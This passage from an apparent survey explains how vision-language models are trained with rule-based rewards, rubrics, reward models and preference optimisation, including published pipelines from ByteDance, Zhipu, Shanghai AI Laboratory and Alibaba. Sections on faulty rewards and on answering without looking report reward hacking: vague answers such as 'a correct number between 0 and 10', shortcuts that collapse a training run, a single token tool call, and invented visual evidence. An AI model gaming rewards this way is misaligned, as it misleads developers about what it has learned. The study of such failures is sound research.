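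The stricter late thresholds helped Griffon-G but hurt Qwen2.5-VL. Griffon-G was already fairly good at locating objects. When Zhan and colleagues trained it without these thresholds, it found more objects, but its boxes were loose and its mAP fell below its starting level. Qwen2.5-VL was weaker and rarely met the stricter thresholds. Switching to them halfway through training gave it a COCO score of 23.3, compared with 26.6 when the early thresholds stayed in place throughout. After the switch, it also found slightly fewer objects than before training. This is expected with GRPO, because if every answer has a recall below 0.75, they all get zero for recall, and that part of the reward no longer favours finding more objects.

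A rule therefore needs tuning too, and the right setting depends on how good the model already is. Scores also fell slightly on ChartQA and SEED, although fine-tuning caused larger drops on GQA and ChartQA.

### Whether the method is human-free

The full title of the Vision-R1 paper calls the method "human-free alignment". This is accurate in the sense that nobody compares answers and there is no reward model to imitate such comparisons.

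The method needs no human preferences, but its correct boxes still come from people. Of the 49,000 examples, 30,000 come from COCO, 9,000 from ODINW-13 and V3Det, and 10,000 from RefCOCO and Visual Genome, all of which rely on human annotation. Zhan and colleagues paid nothing for these labels because others had already collected them. A developer applying the method to a new subject, such as faults in circuit boards, would have to pay someone to draw the boxes.

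Drawing boxes is in some ways a better use of annotators' time than comparing answers. A box takes some care to draw, but it has a fairly definite right position, so annotators have less to disagree about. A rule can also use the same box to score any number of answers from any future model.

Two newer methods fit the phrase "human-free" better. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *VisPlay* that verifiable rewards often depend on costly human labels. They start from unlabelled images and use one model both to generate questions and to answer them. *Vision-Zero* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) alternates between self-play and rule-based rewards on label-free data, and reports better results than methods that use annotations. But without stored answers, there may be nothing to correct a model that misreads an image.

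Another way to avoid annotators is to use a program to generate images, such as charts or puzzles, for which the right answer is already known. Two of the experiments below do this, though the images are much simpler than photographs.

### Learning from a handful of labelled images

Human labels matter less if a model needs very few of them. *Visual-RFT* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2-VL models with GRPO on very small datasets. For naming flowers, pets, aircraft and cars, the reward was 1 for a correct name and 0 for a wrong one, plus a format reward. For detecting objects, the reward was the average IoU of the predicted boxes plus a confidence term, in which a box with confidence $c$ earned $c$ if it matched an object and $1-c$ if it did not.

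| Test of Qwen2-VL-2B | Before | Fine-tuning | Visual-RFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming species and models, 1 example of each | 56.0 | 51.7 | 80.3 |
| The same, 8 examples of each | 56.0 | 60.3 | 85.1 |
| Detecting 8 kinds of object, 1 image of each | 19.6 | 19.5 | 33.6 |
| The same, 8 images of each | 19.6 | 30.2 | 47.4 |
| Finding an object from an indirect description, 239 images | 26.9 | 28.3 | 37.6 |

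Training with the reward on one example of each kind worked better than fine-tuning on eight of each. The detection skill also carried over to new objects. After training with the reward on 48 of COCO's categories, the model's score on 17 others rose from 9.6 to 27.9, compared with 16.7 after fine-tuning.

These results probably overstate the advantage of the reward over imitation. In the examples that Liu, Sun and colleagues show, the fine-tuned model gives only a name, while the model trained with the reward reasons before it answers, so some of the gain may come from the reasoning. Fine-tuning for 200 steps on eight images also makes them easy to memorise. Larger models gained less, and on the 239-image task the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 40.4 to 43.9.

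The detection formula also has a weakness, because it averages over the boxes the model drew and ignores the objects it missed. In the example with five objects, the four boxes would get an average IoU of 0.575, but a model that reported only its best box would get 0.9. Scores on the tests, which count missed objects, still improved. Vision-R1 adds a recall term that accounts for the missed objects.

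### Right answers without looking

Bounding boxes are an unusual case because it is hard to draw a good one without looking at the picture. For most other questions, a rule checks only the final answer, which a model can sometimes get right without looking. Wang, Tian and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking that such a rule cannot distinguish a careful deduction from a lucky guess with an invented explanation.

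Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, measured how much of the improvement comes from learning to see. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on geometry problems, once with the diagrams and once with every diagram replaced by a plain grey canvas, and tested both trained models with the real diagrams. Accuracy was 17.5 percent before training. It rose by 23.8 points after normal training and by 12.5 points after training on grey canvases. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training on grey canvases produced nearly four fifths of the normal gain.

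On questions where the original model already gave a readable answer, training on grey canvases still produced about half of the gain, so the model had learned more than how to format its answers. The improvement nearly disappeared when the trained models were tested without the diagrams. Plausibly, much of the training improved how the model used the information in a diagram and taught it little about extracting that information.

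Long training could even make vision worse. Ye and colleagues trained the smaller model for 400 steps with real diagrams and updated the image encoder as well. In two runs, accuracy on geometry rose to about 44 and 45 percent. They also tested whether the model could find a named point in a plot and read its coordinate. Each item paired two plots that had the same question but different answers, and the model had to get both right, so a model that didn't use the picture would always fail. The score fell from 45.5 percent before training to about 41 percent in both runs, a decline that the geometry benchmark alone would not have revealed. But in a shorter run with the encoder frozen, the larger model improved on this test by 3.5 points.

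They kept the reward and changed the questions. They generated plots of labelled points and asked questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" Moving that point sideways changes the answer but not the question, so the text gives no clue to the answer. Without the image, the untrained model almost never earned the reward for a correct answer. After 100 steps on 2,880 such prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on more crowded plots rose from 42.5 to 87.5 percent. Training on grey canvases produced essentially none of this gain. Adding a caption that gave away the answer cut the gain by nearly two thirds, even with the images present. These results are strong, but so far they cover plots of points and not photographs.

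In *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain why a reward for the final answer teaches perception so weakly. They turned Sudoku grids and graph-colouring puzzles into pictures and had small models first copy out the puzzle as text, then solve it, so that they could score the two steps separately. Under this reward, a perfect copy earns nothing if the model then fails to solve the puzzle. The correlation between the reward and correct copying was only 0.34 to 0.43, compared with 0.65 to 1.00 for correct solving.

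They then split the reward between the copy and the final answer. With the best split, the share of puzzles solved rose by 2.0 to 6.0 points in three of four settings and fell by 1.6 in the fourth. Each test had 500 puzzles, so any one of these differences could be due to chance, but rewarding copying consistently improved copying.

### Rewarding a description that can stand in for the image

Photographs have no perfect text copy to compare with. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, get around this by testing whether a description is good enough to replace the picture:

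1. The model receives the image and the question. It writes a description, then its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the stored one and gives the answer reward.
3. The same model receives the question and its own description, without the image, and answers again.
4. If this second answer is also correct, the description earns a visual reward.

In the motorcycle example, suppose the question is how many people are riding and the stored answer is zero. The description "A motorcycle is parked at the kerb with nobody on it" gives enough information to answer correctly on the second attempt. "A motorcycle at the side of a road" doesn't mention whether anyone is riding, and "A woman sits on a motorcycle" leads to the wrong answer.

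Li, Yu and colleagues trained on 47,000 questions from 24 public datasets. For comparison, they used the same data to reproduce an earlier method that rewards only the answer. That method is also called Vision-R1 but is unrelated to the one for boxes. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 41.5 before training, 50.7 with the answer reward alone and 52.2 with both the answer and visual rewards. For MiMo-VL-7B, the figures were 44.4, 46.0 and 49.5. The answer reward accounted for most of the Qwen model's gain, while adding the visual reward accounted for most of MiMo's.

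The method needs no separate judge, but the model has to answer every question twice, so twenty steps of training took about 13 hours instead of 10.5. The method is also only partly "self-rewarding", because the stored answers decide both rewards.

The evidence that models rely less on shortcuts is weak. Li, Yu and colleagues counted how often a model answered correctly despite an insufficient description. They report that the visual reward lowered this rate from 10.1 to 9.8 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the seven benchmark scores behind those figures average 8.7 percent both with and without the reward. When its scores are averaged the same way, the smaller model improves modestly, from 9.1 to 8.4 percent.

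One reason may be that the visual reward also depends on reasoning. If the model can't solve a puzzle, even a perfect description gets no reward. Wu and colleagues tested this kind of reward on their graph-colouring puzzles. With one attempt per description, its correlation with correct copying was 0.32, no better than the ordinary answer reward's. With four attempts, the correlation rose to 0.66, but this took more computing. With a stronger model as the teacher, it reached 0.96.

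The reward also checks only whether a description is sufficient to answer the question, not whether it is true. It does not penalise false details that are irrelevant to the question, and it would not penalise a model for writing the answer into the description.

Other methods check perception more directly. Some compare what the model says it sees with stored annotations, but *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) notes that this doesn't ensure that the model uses what it saw. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a separate model, PERCEVAL, to find phrases in the reasoning that contradict the image. Training then penalises only the tokens in those phrases, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. But this brings back a learned reward model, whose mistakes the policy can exploit.

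### Rubrics for what rules cannot check

Much of what people want from a vision-language model, such as a good description of a street scene, has no single correct answer for a rule to check against. Rules also don't measure tone or tact. If someone uploads their own drawing of a six-fingered hand and asks how many fingers it has, the answer "six" earns the same reward whether the model adds a kind remark or mocks the drawing.

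Rubrics are an attempt to cover some of this. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria, written in ordinary language, for a given prompt. A judge model scores the answer on each criterion, and the reward combines the scores, usually as a weighted sum. For a description of the parked motorcycle, the criteria might be that the answer says nobody is riding, names a brand only if the picture shows it, and is easy to follow.

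In multimodal training, researchers have mostly used rubrics to judge the reasoning behind an answer. *AutoRubric* (2025) argues that rewards for final answers alone don't teach reliable reasoning. In *RuCL* (2026), the judge receives the image, the correct answer and the model's full response, and must cite evidence for each criterion before scoring it 0 or 1. *Genesis* (2026) uses rubric scores to separate well-grounded answers from those that are correct but badly reasoned. Its judge, Qwen3-32B, accepts only text, so it can detect contradictions between steps but can't check whether a step misread the image.

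A rubric makes a reward easier to inspect, since a developer can see which criterion an answer failed. The reward is still not a rule, because a model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. *Autorubric* (2026), a separate project with almost the same name, draws this distinction and tests such a reward on text. Experts had written roughly seven criteria for each of 402 prompts. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass over the data and then declined. On 81 other prompts, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. Answers also became a third shorter, so the model was not just writing more to satisfy the judge. However, the same 81 prompts were used to choose the best version of the model, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it is.

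Rubrics also bring back some of the human work that rules avoid. Experts wrote these criteria prompt by prompt, and any criterion they missed has no effect on the reward. Having a model write the criteria is cheaper, but then the reward depends on a model both to write the criteria and to judge answers against them.

### How much a model forgets

Further training can damage skills a model already has, but rule-based rewards seem to do less damage than fine-tuning. When Liu, Sun and colleagues trained a model to name flowers, fine-tuning made it much worse at naming pets, while training with rewards did not. The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning works on answers the model already gives, so the model can improve without changing much, whereas fine-tuning pushes it towards text it might never have written.

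In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this over a long sequence of tasks. They split 200 kinds of object into ten groups and trained Qwen2-VL-2B on one group after another, with five images of each kind and no access to earlier groups. They ran a similar object-detection test on COCO with a larger model and five groups. They measured forgetting as the average drop from a model's best score on a group to its score at the end.

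| Training | Naming objects: final accuracy | Naming objects: forgetting | Detection: final score | Detection: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 64.5 | 39.8 | 7.1 | 13.4 |
| GRPO | 74.7 | 20.0 | 14.6 | 6.7 |
| GRPO with a retention reward (RaPO) | 85.9 | 4.7 | 19.3 | 1.4 |

GRPO halved the forgetting, and Lou and colleagues traced the rest to answers that are equally correct but differ in how far they depart from the model's earlier behaviour. To test this, they changed the reward for groups in which every answer was correct. Forgetting fell when only the answers closest to the earlier behaviour kept their reward, and rose when only the most distant ones did.

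Their method, RaPO, turns this into a bonus. For each answer, it takes the average log-ratio per token between the current model and the model from before the latest task. If this drift $D$ is negative, it counts as zero. The answer then receives

$$R=R_{\text{task}}+0.5\,e^{-20D}$$

Two correct answers with drifts of 0.01 and 0.05 get bonuses of about 0.41 and 0.18. Ordinary GRPO would give them the same advantage, but with the bonus, training favours the one closer to the old model. The KL penalty can't give them different advantages, because GRPO leaves it out of the advantage calculation. Lou and colleagues found that the penalty reduced forgetting only modestly. RaPO also smooths the scale of the advantages between tasks, so the bonus may not account for the whole improvement.

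These sequences are harsher than most real training, since each group introduces new names and includes none of the old examples. When the categories stayed the same and only the style of the images changed, even fine-tuning caused very little forgetting, with drops of about 1 point. Lou and colleagues also chose an older, small model because newer ones may already recognise most of these objects.

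## How released models combine human preferences, reward models and rules

Most of the experiments so far tested one method on a small model. A company that releases a model has to improve many skills at once, from reading charts to discussing photographs, so it combines several methods. Four technical reports from 2025 describe such combinations in detail for Seed1.5-VL from ByteDance, GLM-4.5V from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, InternVL3.5 from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Qwen3-VL from Alibaba. All the developers except ByteDance published their models' weights.

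### The order of the stages

All four developers start with supervised fine-tuning and finish with reinforcement learning. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes repeating these two stages in a loop for four rounds. After each round of reinforcement learning, the model answers difficult new questions, and its correct answers become fine-tuning examples for the next round.

Zhipu's team follows a similar sequence in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025). They first fine-tune the model on long worked solutions to teach it a format and a style of reasoning, then use reinforcement learning to train every skill at once.

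Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, put mixed preference optimisation between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They used 56 million examples for fine-tuning, about 200,000 preference pairs for mixed preference optimisation, and about 70,000 questions for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage uses GSPO, a method related to GRPO that limits the average change in probability over a whole answer instead of the change at each token.

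Alibaba's training sequence is the longest. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, fine-tuning used about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text-only. Alibaba then trained smaller models on a stronger model's answers, and later trained them to match its token probabilities on answers they generated themselves. This step used no images, but it also improved reasoning about images. Reinforcement learning came in two parts, one on about 30,000 questions whose answers programs can check and one on general tasks.

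| Model | Training after fine-tuning | Programs mainly check | Models mainly judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.5-VL | Reinforcement learning with both kinds of reward, in rounds | Maths and science, boxes, puzzles | General requests |
| GLM-4.5V | Reinforcement learning with both kinds of reward | Numbers, copied text, boxes | Long documents, guessing where a photo was taken, open-ended answers |
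| InternVL3.5 | Mixed preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning | Questions with known answers | None described |
| Qwen3-VL | Learning from a stronger model, reinforcement learning with programs, then with both | Maths, code, puzzles, boxes, required formats | Open-ended and subjective requests |

Moonshot AI relies even more on text. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model pretrained on text and images together, fine-tuned on text alone, and then trained on both with reinforcement learning. The team found that adding human-designed visual examples to the fine-tuning data made the model generalise worse.

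### Programs that call on models

In these pipelines, rule-based checks often rely partly on a model's judgement. Zhipu's checker for mathematics uses a symbolic algebra program to compare numbers, allowing a small tolerance. If the answer isn't a number, the checker looks for an exact match or uses a language model to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. Physics and chemistry answers with units also go to a language model.

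The right rule depends on the task. "43" and "43.0" are the same answer to a maths problem, but not when the task is to copy text from a picture. For copied text, Zhipu's team counts the single-character edits $d$ that separate the model's text from the correct text, and gives a reward of

$$r=1-\frac{d}{\max(n_{\text{answer}},\,n_{\text{correct}})}$$

where $n$ is the length of each text. If a shop sign says "BAKERY" and the model reads "BAKERS", one of six letters is wrong and the reward is 0.83.

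Alibaba scores answers with programs where it can, and elsewhere uses two of its earlier models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Qwen3, as judges. The judges are given a correct reference answer, so they can accept a right answer in unusual wording that a program would reject. This solves the problem that kept general questions about photographs out of mixed preference optimisation. However, the policy could learn to produce wrong answers that the judges accept.

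Developers also choose questions that are hard to get right by luck. ByteDance and Zhipu turn multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, because a model that guesses among four options gets a reward a quarter of the time. ByteDance's team samples 16 answers to each science or maths question and drops the question if none or more than 75 percent are right. It also removes questions that a model can answer from the text or a caption alone. Alibaba discards maths problems from its fine-tuning data if one of its models solves them without the picture. These filters address part of the problem that Ye and colleagues found when they trained on grey canvases.

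Alibaba's team also uses reinforcement learning to correct false expectations that fine-tuning has strengthened. The training includes questions where the usual answer is wrong, such as counting an unexpected number of objects, and questions about difficult clock faces. A picture of a motorcycle without a rider would also suit this training, because the model has to answer from what the picture shows instead of what is likely.

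For open-ended requests, developers still need a model to score quality. Zhipu's reward model for fluency and following instructions is text-based, so it presumably can't detect when a well-written description mentions a rider who isn't in the image. ByteDance's reward model takes the image as input. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), like the larger projects, separates tasks that have a right answer from those that don't. It uses box overlap, distances and model-based checks where there is a right answer, and a judge that compares two responses where there isn't, with added penalties to discourage reward hacking.

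### Where people's judgements enter

Of the four 2025 reports, only ByteDance's describes people comparing answers about images. Several in-house models answer each question, and filters keep the answers varied and similar in length. Annotators compare the answers on a five-point scale, mark faults such as hallucinations, and explain them. They also pick the answer that needs the least editing and correct it, so there is a good answer even when every model's answer is flawed. The procedure combines the rankings and written reasons of MM-RLHF with corrections like those in RLHF-V.

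To save time, ByteDance's latest reward model ranks the answers first, and annotators start from its ranking. The team expects this to make the labels more consistent and objective. The labels probably are more consistent, but partly because annotators may defer to the model's ranking. If the reward model misses a rider that an answer invented, a hurried annotator may miss it too, and the error will enter the next reward model's training data.

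ByteDance also ranks answers without annotators, using questions with known answers. Correct answers in the required format rank highest, followed by wrong answers in that format and then wrong answers that ignore the format. The team decided against POVID's method of inserting errors into good answers because such edits leave a telltale pattern.

Crowdworkers also collected images and produced about 13,000 fine-tuning examples for Seed1.5-VL. For later, harder examples, the model generated answers and people corrected them, which the team found much more efficient than having people write answers from scratch.

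In the other three pipelines, people mostly prepare questions. Zhipu's experts label each question's difficulty, and Alibaba's annotators help clean the questions for reinforcement learning. Wang, Gao and colleagues reuse preference pairs from earlier work, most of which came from checking answers against known answers. Zhipu's team calls part of its training reinforcement learning from human feedback, but doesn't describe the human comparisons behind its reward model.

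### Putting different rewards on one scale

To train on both kinds of reward at once, a developer has to put the score for a correct count on the same scale as the score for a pleasant caption. ByteDance's reward model compares the policy's answer with a reference answer, and the reward comes from the probability the reward model assigns to its verdict. It compares the answers in both orders to reduce position bias. The probability lies between 0 and 1, and the team scales the programs' scores to the same range, which lets a single value model predict both.

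Rewards in the same range can still affect the policy very differently. Suppose a program gives 1 to half of the answers and 0 to the rest, while a judge gives 0.52 to half and 0.48 to the rest. If the value model predicts 0.5 in both cases, the advantages are ±0.5 for the program's rewards and ±0.02 for the judge's, so the program's rewards have 25 times the weight in the policy update.

GRPO, which Zhipu uses, would rescale both sets of rewards to advantages of +1 and −1. This would keep either task from dominating training, but small differences in the judge's scores would count as much as large ones.

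The mixture of questions also matters. Zhipu runs small experiments on each skill to decide its share of the data, and Alibaba keeps each task's share of every batch fixed during its reasoning stage. ByteDance shuffles questions that a program checks together with questions that the reward model judges. It samples four or eight answers to each of the first kind but only one to each of the second. GRPO wouldn't allow a single answer, because it compares several answers to the same question.

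These shares change during training as questions become too easy. In one of Zhipu's early experiments, the model's accuracy was above 90 percent on more than half of the questions after 200 steps. If a model has a 90 percent chance of answering a question correctly, eight sampled answers will all be correct 43 percent of the time, and they then provide no training signal for GRPO. Zhipu's team therefore favours questions of medium difficulty and samples more answers than it needs. If half of the groups of answers were entirely correct or entirely wrong in the last step, the team samples about twice as many in the next.

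These developers make little use of the KL penalty. Wang, Gao and colleagues leave it out of the reinforcement learning stage. Zhipu's team dropped it too. The team found that its vision-language models moved away from their starting point faster than text-only models do, but that penalising this held back their abilities. ByteDance uses no penalty for questions that programs check. For the rest, it uses a coefficient of 0.00001 to limit reward hacking. At that coefficient, an answer would have to become $e^{100}$ times as probable to lose 0.001 points in PPO's reward formula. With the penalty this weak or absent, the result depends heavily on the quality of the rewards.

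### When one reward is faulty

Zhipu's team reports that after more than 500 training steps with a carelessly designed checker, a model answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10". When asked for a speed in a relativity problem, it replied that the speed was very close to that of light. Some of the language models acting as judges accepted these answers. Both replies are true in a sense, so a judge that checks only for contradictions with the stored answer won't find any.

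A faulty reward for one skill can also damage other skills that have good rewards. In one of Zhipu's runs, the checker for science and maths was well tuned, but the checkers for two groups of miscellaneous image questions were not. On questions about a single image, the reward rose without any gain in accuracy. On questions about several images, the model found shortcuts that repeatedly passed the checker. After about 150 steps, the science and maths reward stopped rising, and scores on MMMU, MathVista and another science benchmark fell sharply.

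The team concludes that a weakness in the reward for one skill can make the whole training run collapse. This is plausible, because all the skills share the same parameters. But two checkers were badly tuned in this run, so one alone might not have caused the collapse. It also isn't clear whether a KL penalty would have prevented it.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) finds, by contrast, that the training of text-only models is robust to erroneous rewards. Both findings could be right if the errors differ. A checker that marks one answer in ten wrongly at random slows learning, but the policy can't exploit it. A checker that always accepts "a correct number" gives the policy a reliable way to earn rewards, which it will use more and more often once it has found it.

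Qwen3-VL learned a different shortcut when Alibaba's team trained it to use tools, for example to zoom in on part of an image. One reward checked the final answer, and another checked whether the model interpreted the tool's output sensibly. A single tool call was enough to satisfy both, so the model learned to make only one, regardless of the task. The team added a third reward that compares the number of calls with a target, which Qwen2.5-VL-72B sets in advance based on the task's difficulty. A model could also satisfy this reward by making calls that contribute nothing, although the second reward should discourage that.

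Other faults are harder to catch because the final answer is right. ByteDance gives its reward model only the answer, without the reasoning before it. This leaves the policy free to find better ways of reasoning, but the reward model cannot penalise it for inventing visual evidence in that reasoning. Zhipu's team acknowledges that its rewards may reinforce hallucinated reasoning when it leads to a correct answer.

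### What each stage adds

Wang, Gao and colleagues give the clearest comparison of training stages because they trained the same fine-tuned model in several ways. Their scores are averages over seven benchmarks of mathematics and reasoning with images.

| Training of InternVL3.5-8B after fine-tuning | Average score | Gain | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | – | – |
| Mixed preference optimisation | 56.3 | 2.7 | 300 |
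| Reinforcement learning, one pass | 57.3 | 3.7 | 5,500 |
| Reinforcement learning, two passes | 58.2 | 4.6 | 11,000 |
| Mixed preference optimisation, then one pass of reinforcement learning | 60.3 | 6.7 | 5,800 |

Preference optimisation achieved almost three quarters of the gain from one pass of reinforcement learning with about a twentieth of the computation. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, its 300 hours cost about $600, compared with $11,000 for reinforcement learning. The $600 probably excludes the cost of generating the answers, which came from an existing dataset. That cost matters less if a developer uses the same answer pairs to train many models, as this team did.

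Running both stages was also better than spending twice as long on reinforcement learning. Wang, Gao and colleagues argue that preference optimisation prepares the model for reinforcement learning by making its answers better and its training more stable. The scores give this only slight support, because reinforcement learning added 4.0 points after preference optimisation and 3.7 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The gains from the two stages seem simply to add together.

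The pattern was similar for eight models with 1 to 241 billion parameters. Preference optimisation added 1.7 to 3.7 points, and reinforcement learning then added 2.9 to 9.6. Reinforcement learning contributed more for all but one model. Much of the largest gain, for the 2-billion-parameter model, came from a single maths benchmark, WeMath, where the score rose from 28.1 to 48.5.

Wang, Gao and colleagues credit these two stages with most of the improvement over the previous generation, InternVL3. This is true for several model sizes, but not for the 8-billion-parameter model, which has the headline gain of 16 points. That model had already gained 9.3 of those points by the end of fine-tuning, probably because of a newer language model and better reasoning examples.

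This comparison, like the one for InternVL3, lacks a model fine-tuned further on only the chosen answers. Since all seven benchmarks test reasoning, the results don't show how either stage affects hallucinations or conversation. On HallusionBench, a test of hallucination and visual illusion, the largest InternVL3.5 model scored 57.3, while GLM-4.5V scored 65.4. Wang, Gao and colleagues name this as a remaining weakness.

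Gains from fine-tuning can disappear after reinforcement learning. When Zhipu's team extended fine-tuning from 1,000 to 2,000 steps, the model scored about two points higher, but after reinforcement learning the two versions were almost equal. ByteDance's team found that a stronger fine-tuned model led to a stronger final one, but it had added better answers from its latest model, whereas Zhipu had trained for longer. More fine-tuning may help only if it teaches the model something it wouldn't have learned from reinforcement learning.

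Training on one skill can help others. Zhipu's team trained the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4.1V separately on four skills: science and maths, text and charts, locating objects, and operating software from screenshots. They then trained it on all four together. Training only on operating software improved results on all five groups of benchmarks, including general questions, which had no training data of their own. Training on all four skills gave better results than training on any single skill in three of the five groups, but not in locating objects or operating software.

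Moonshot's team saw a similar effect between images and text. After reinforcement learning on visual tasks, *Kimi K2.5* scored higher on three text-only benchmarks. Its score rose from 84.7 to 86.4 on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and from 84.3 to 86.4 on a set of graduate-level science questions. These gains don't show that the images were responsible, because training on text for the same number of steps might have raised the scores as much.

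ByteDance reports 1.3 million processor-hours for pretraining, but only 60,000 for reinforcement learning and 24,000 for the reward model. At the same assumed $2 an hour, the reward model's computing would still cost $48,000, enough to buy 160,000 human comparisons at the 30 cents each that Sun and colleagues paid. For a developer of this size, human labels may not be the larger part of a reward model's cost.

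### What developers don't publish

ByteDance's account of its post-training explains how annotators work but doesn't give the number of comparisons, annotators or hours. It also omits the annotators' pay, how often they agree, and what share of the preference data came from people. Outsiders can copy the procedure, but they can't work out what it cost or whether a cheaper one would have done as well.

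Publishing a model's weights doesn't settle these questions either. Kimi K2.5 has public weights, but NVIDIA's documentation for it gives only the amount of training data, about 15 trillion tokens, and lists the labelling method as "Undisclosed". Alibaba's report on Qwen3-VL describes no human comparisons, but earlier Qwen models judged its responses, so any human preferences that influenced those models also affect Qwen3-VL.

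All of these reports come from Chinese developers, and most concern models with public weights. They don't cover how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train the strongest commercial models, or how many human judgements about images those companies buy, so human comparisons may be more common than published work suggests. A company with a popular chat service could also collect preferences from its own users very cheaply, and would have little reason to share them with competitors.
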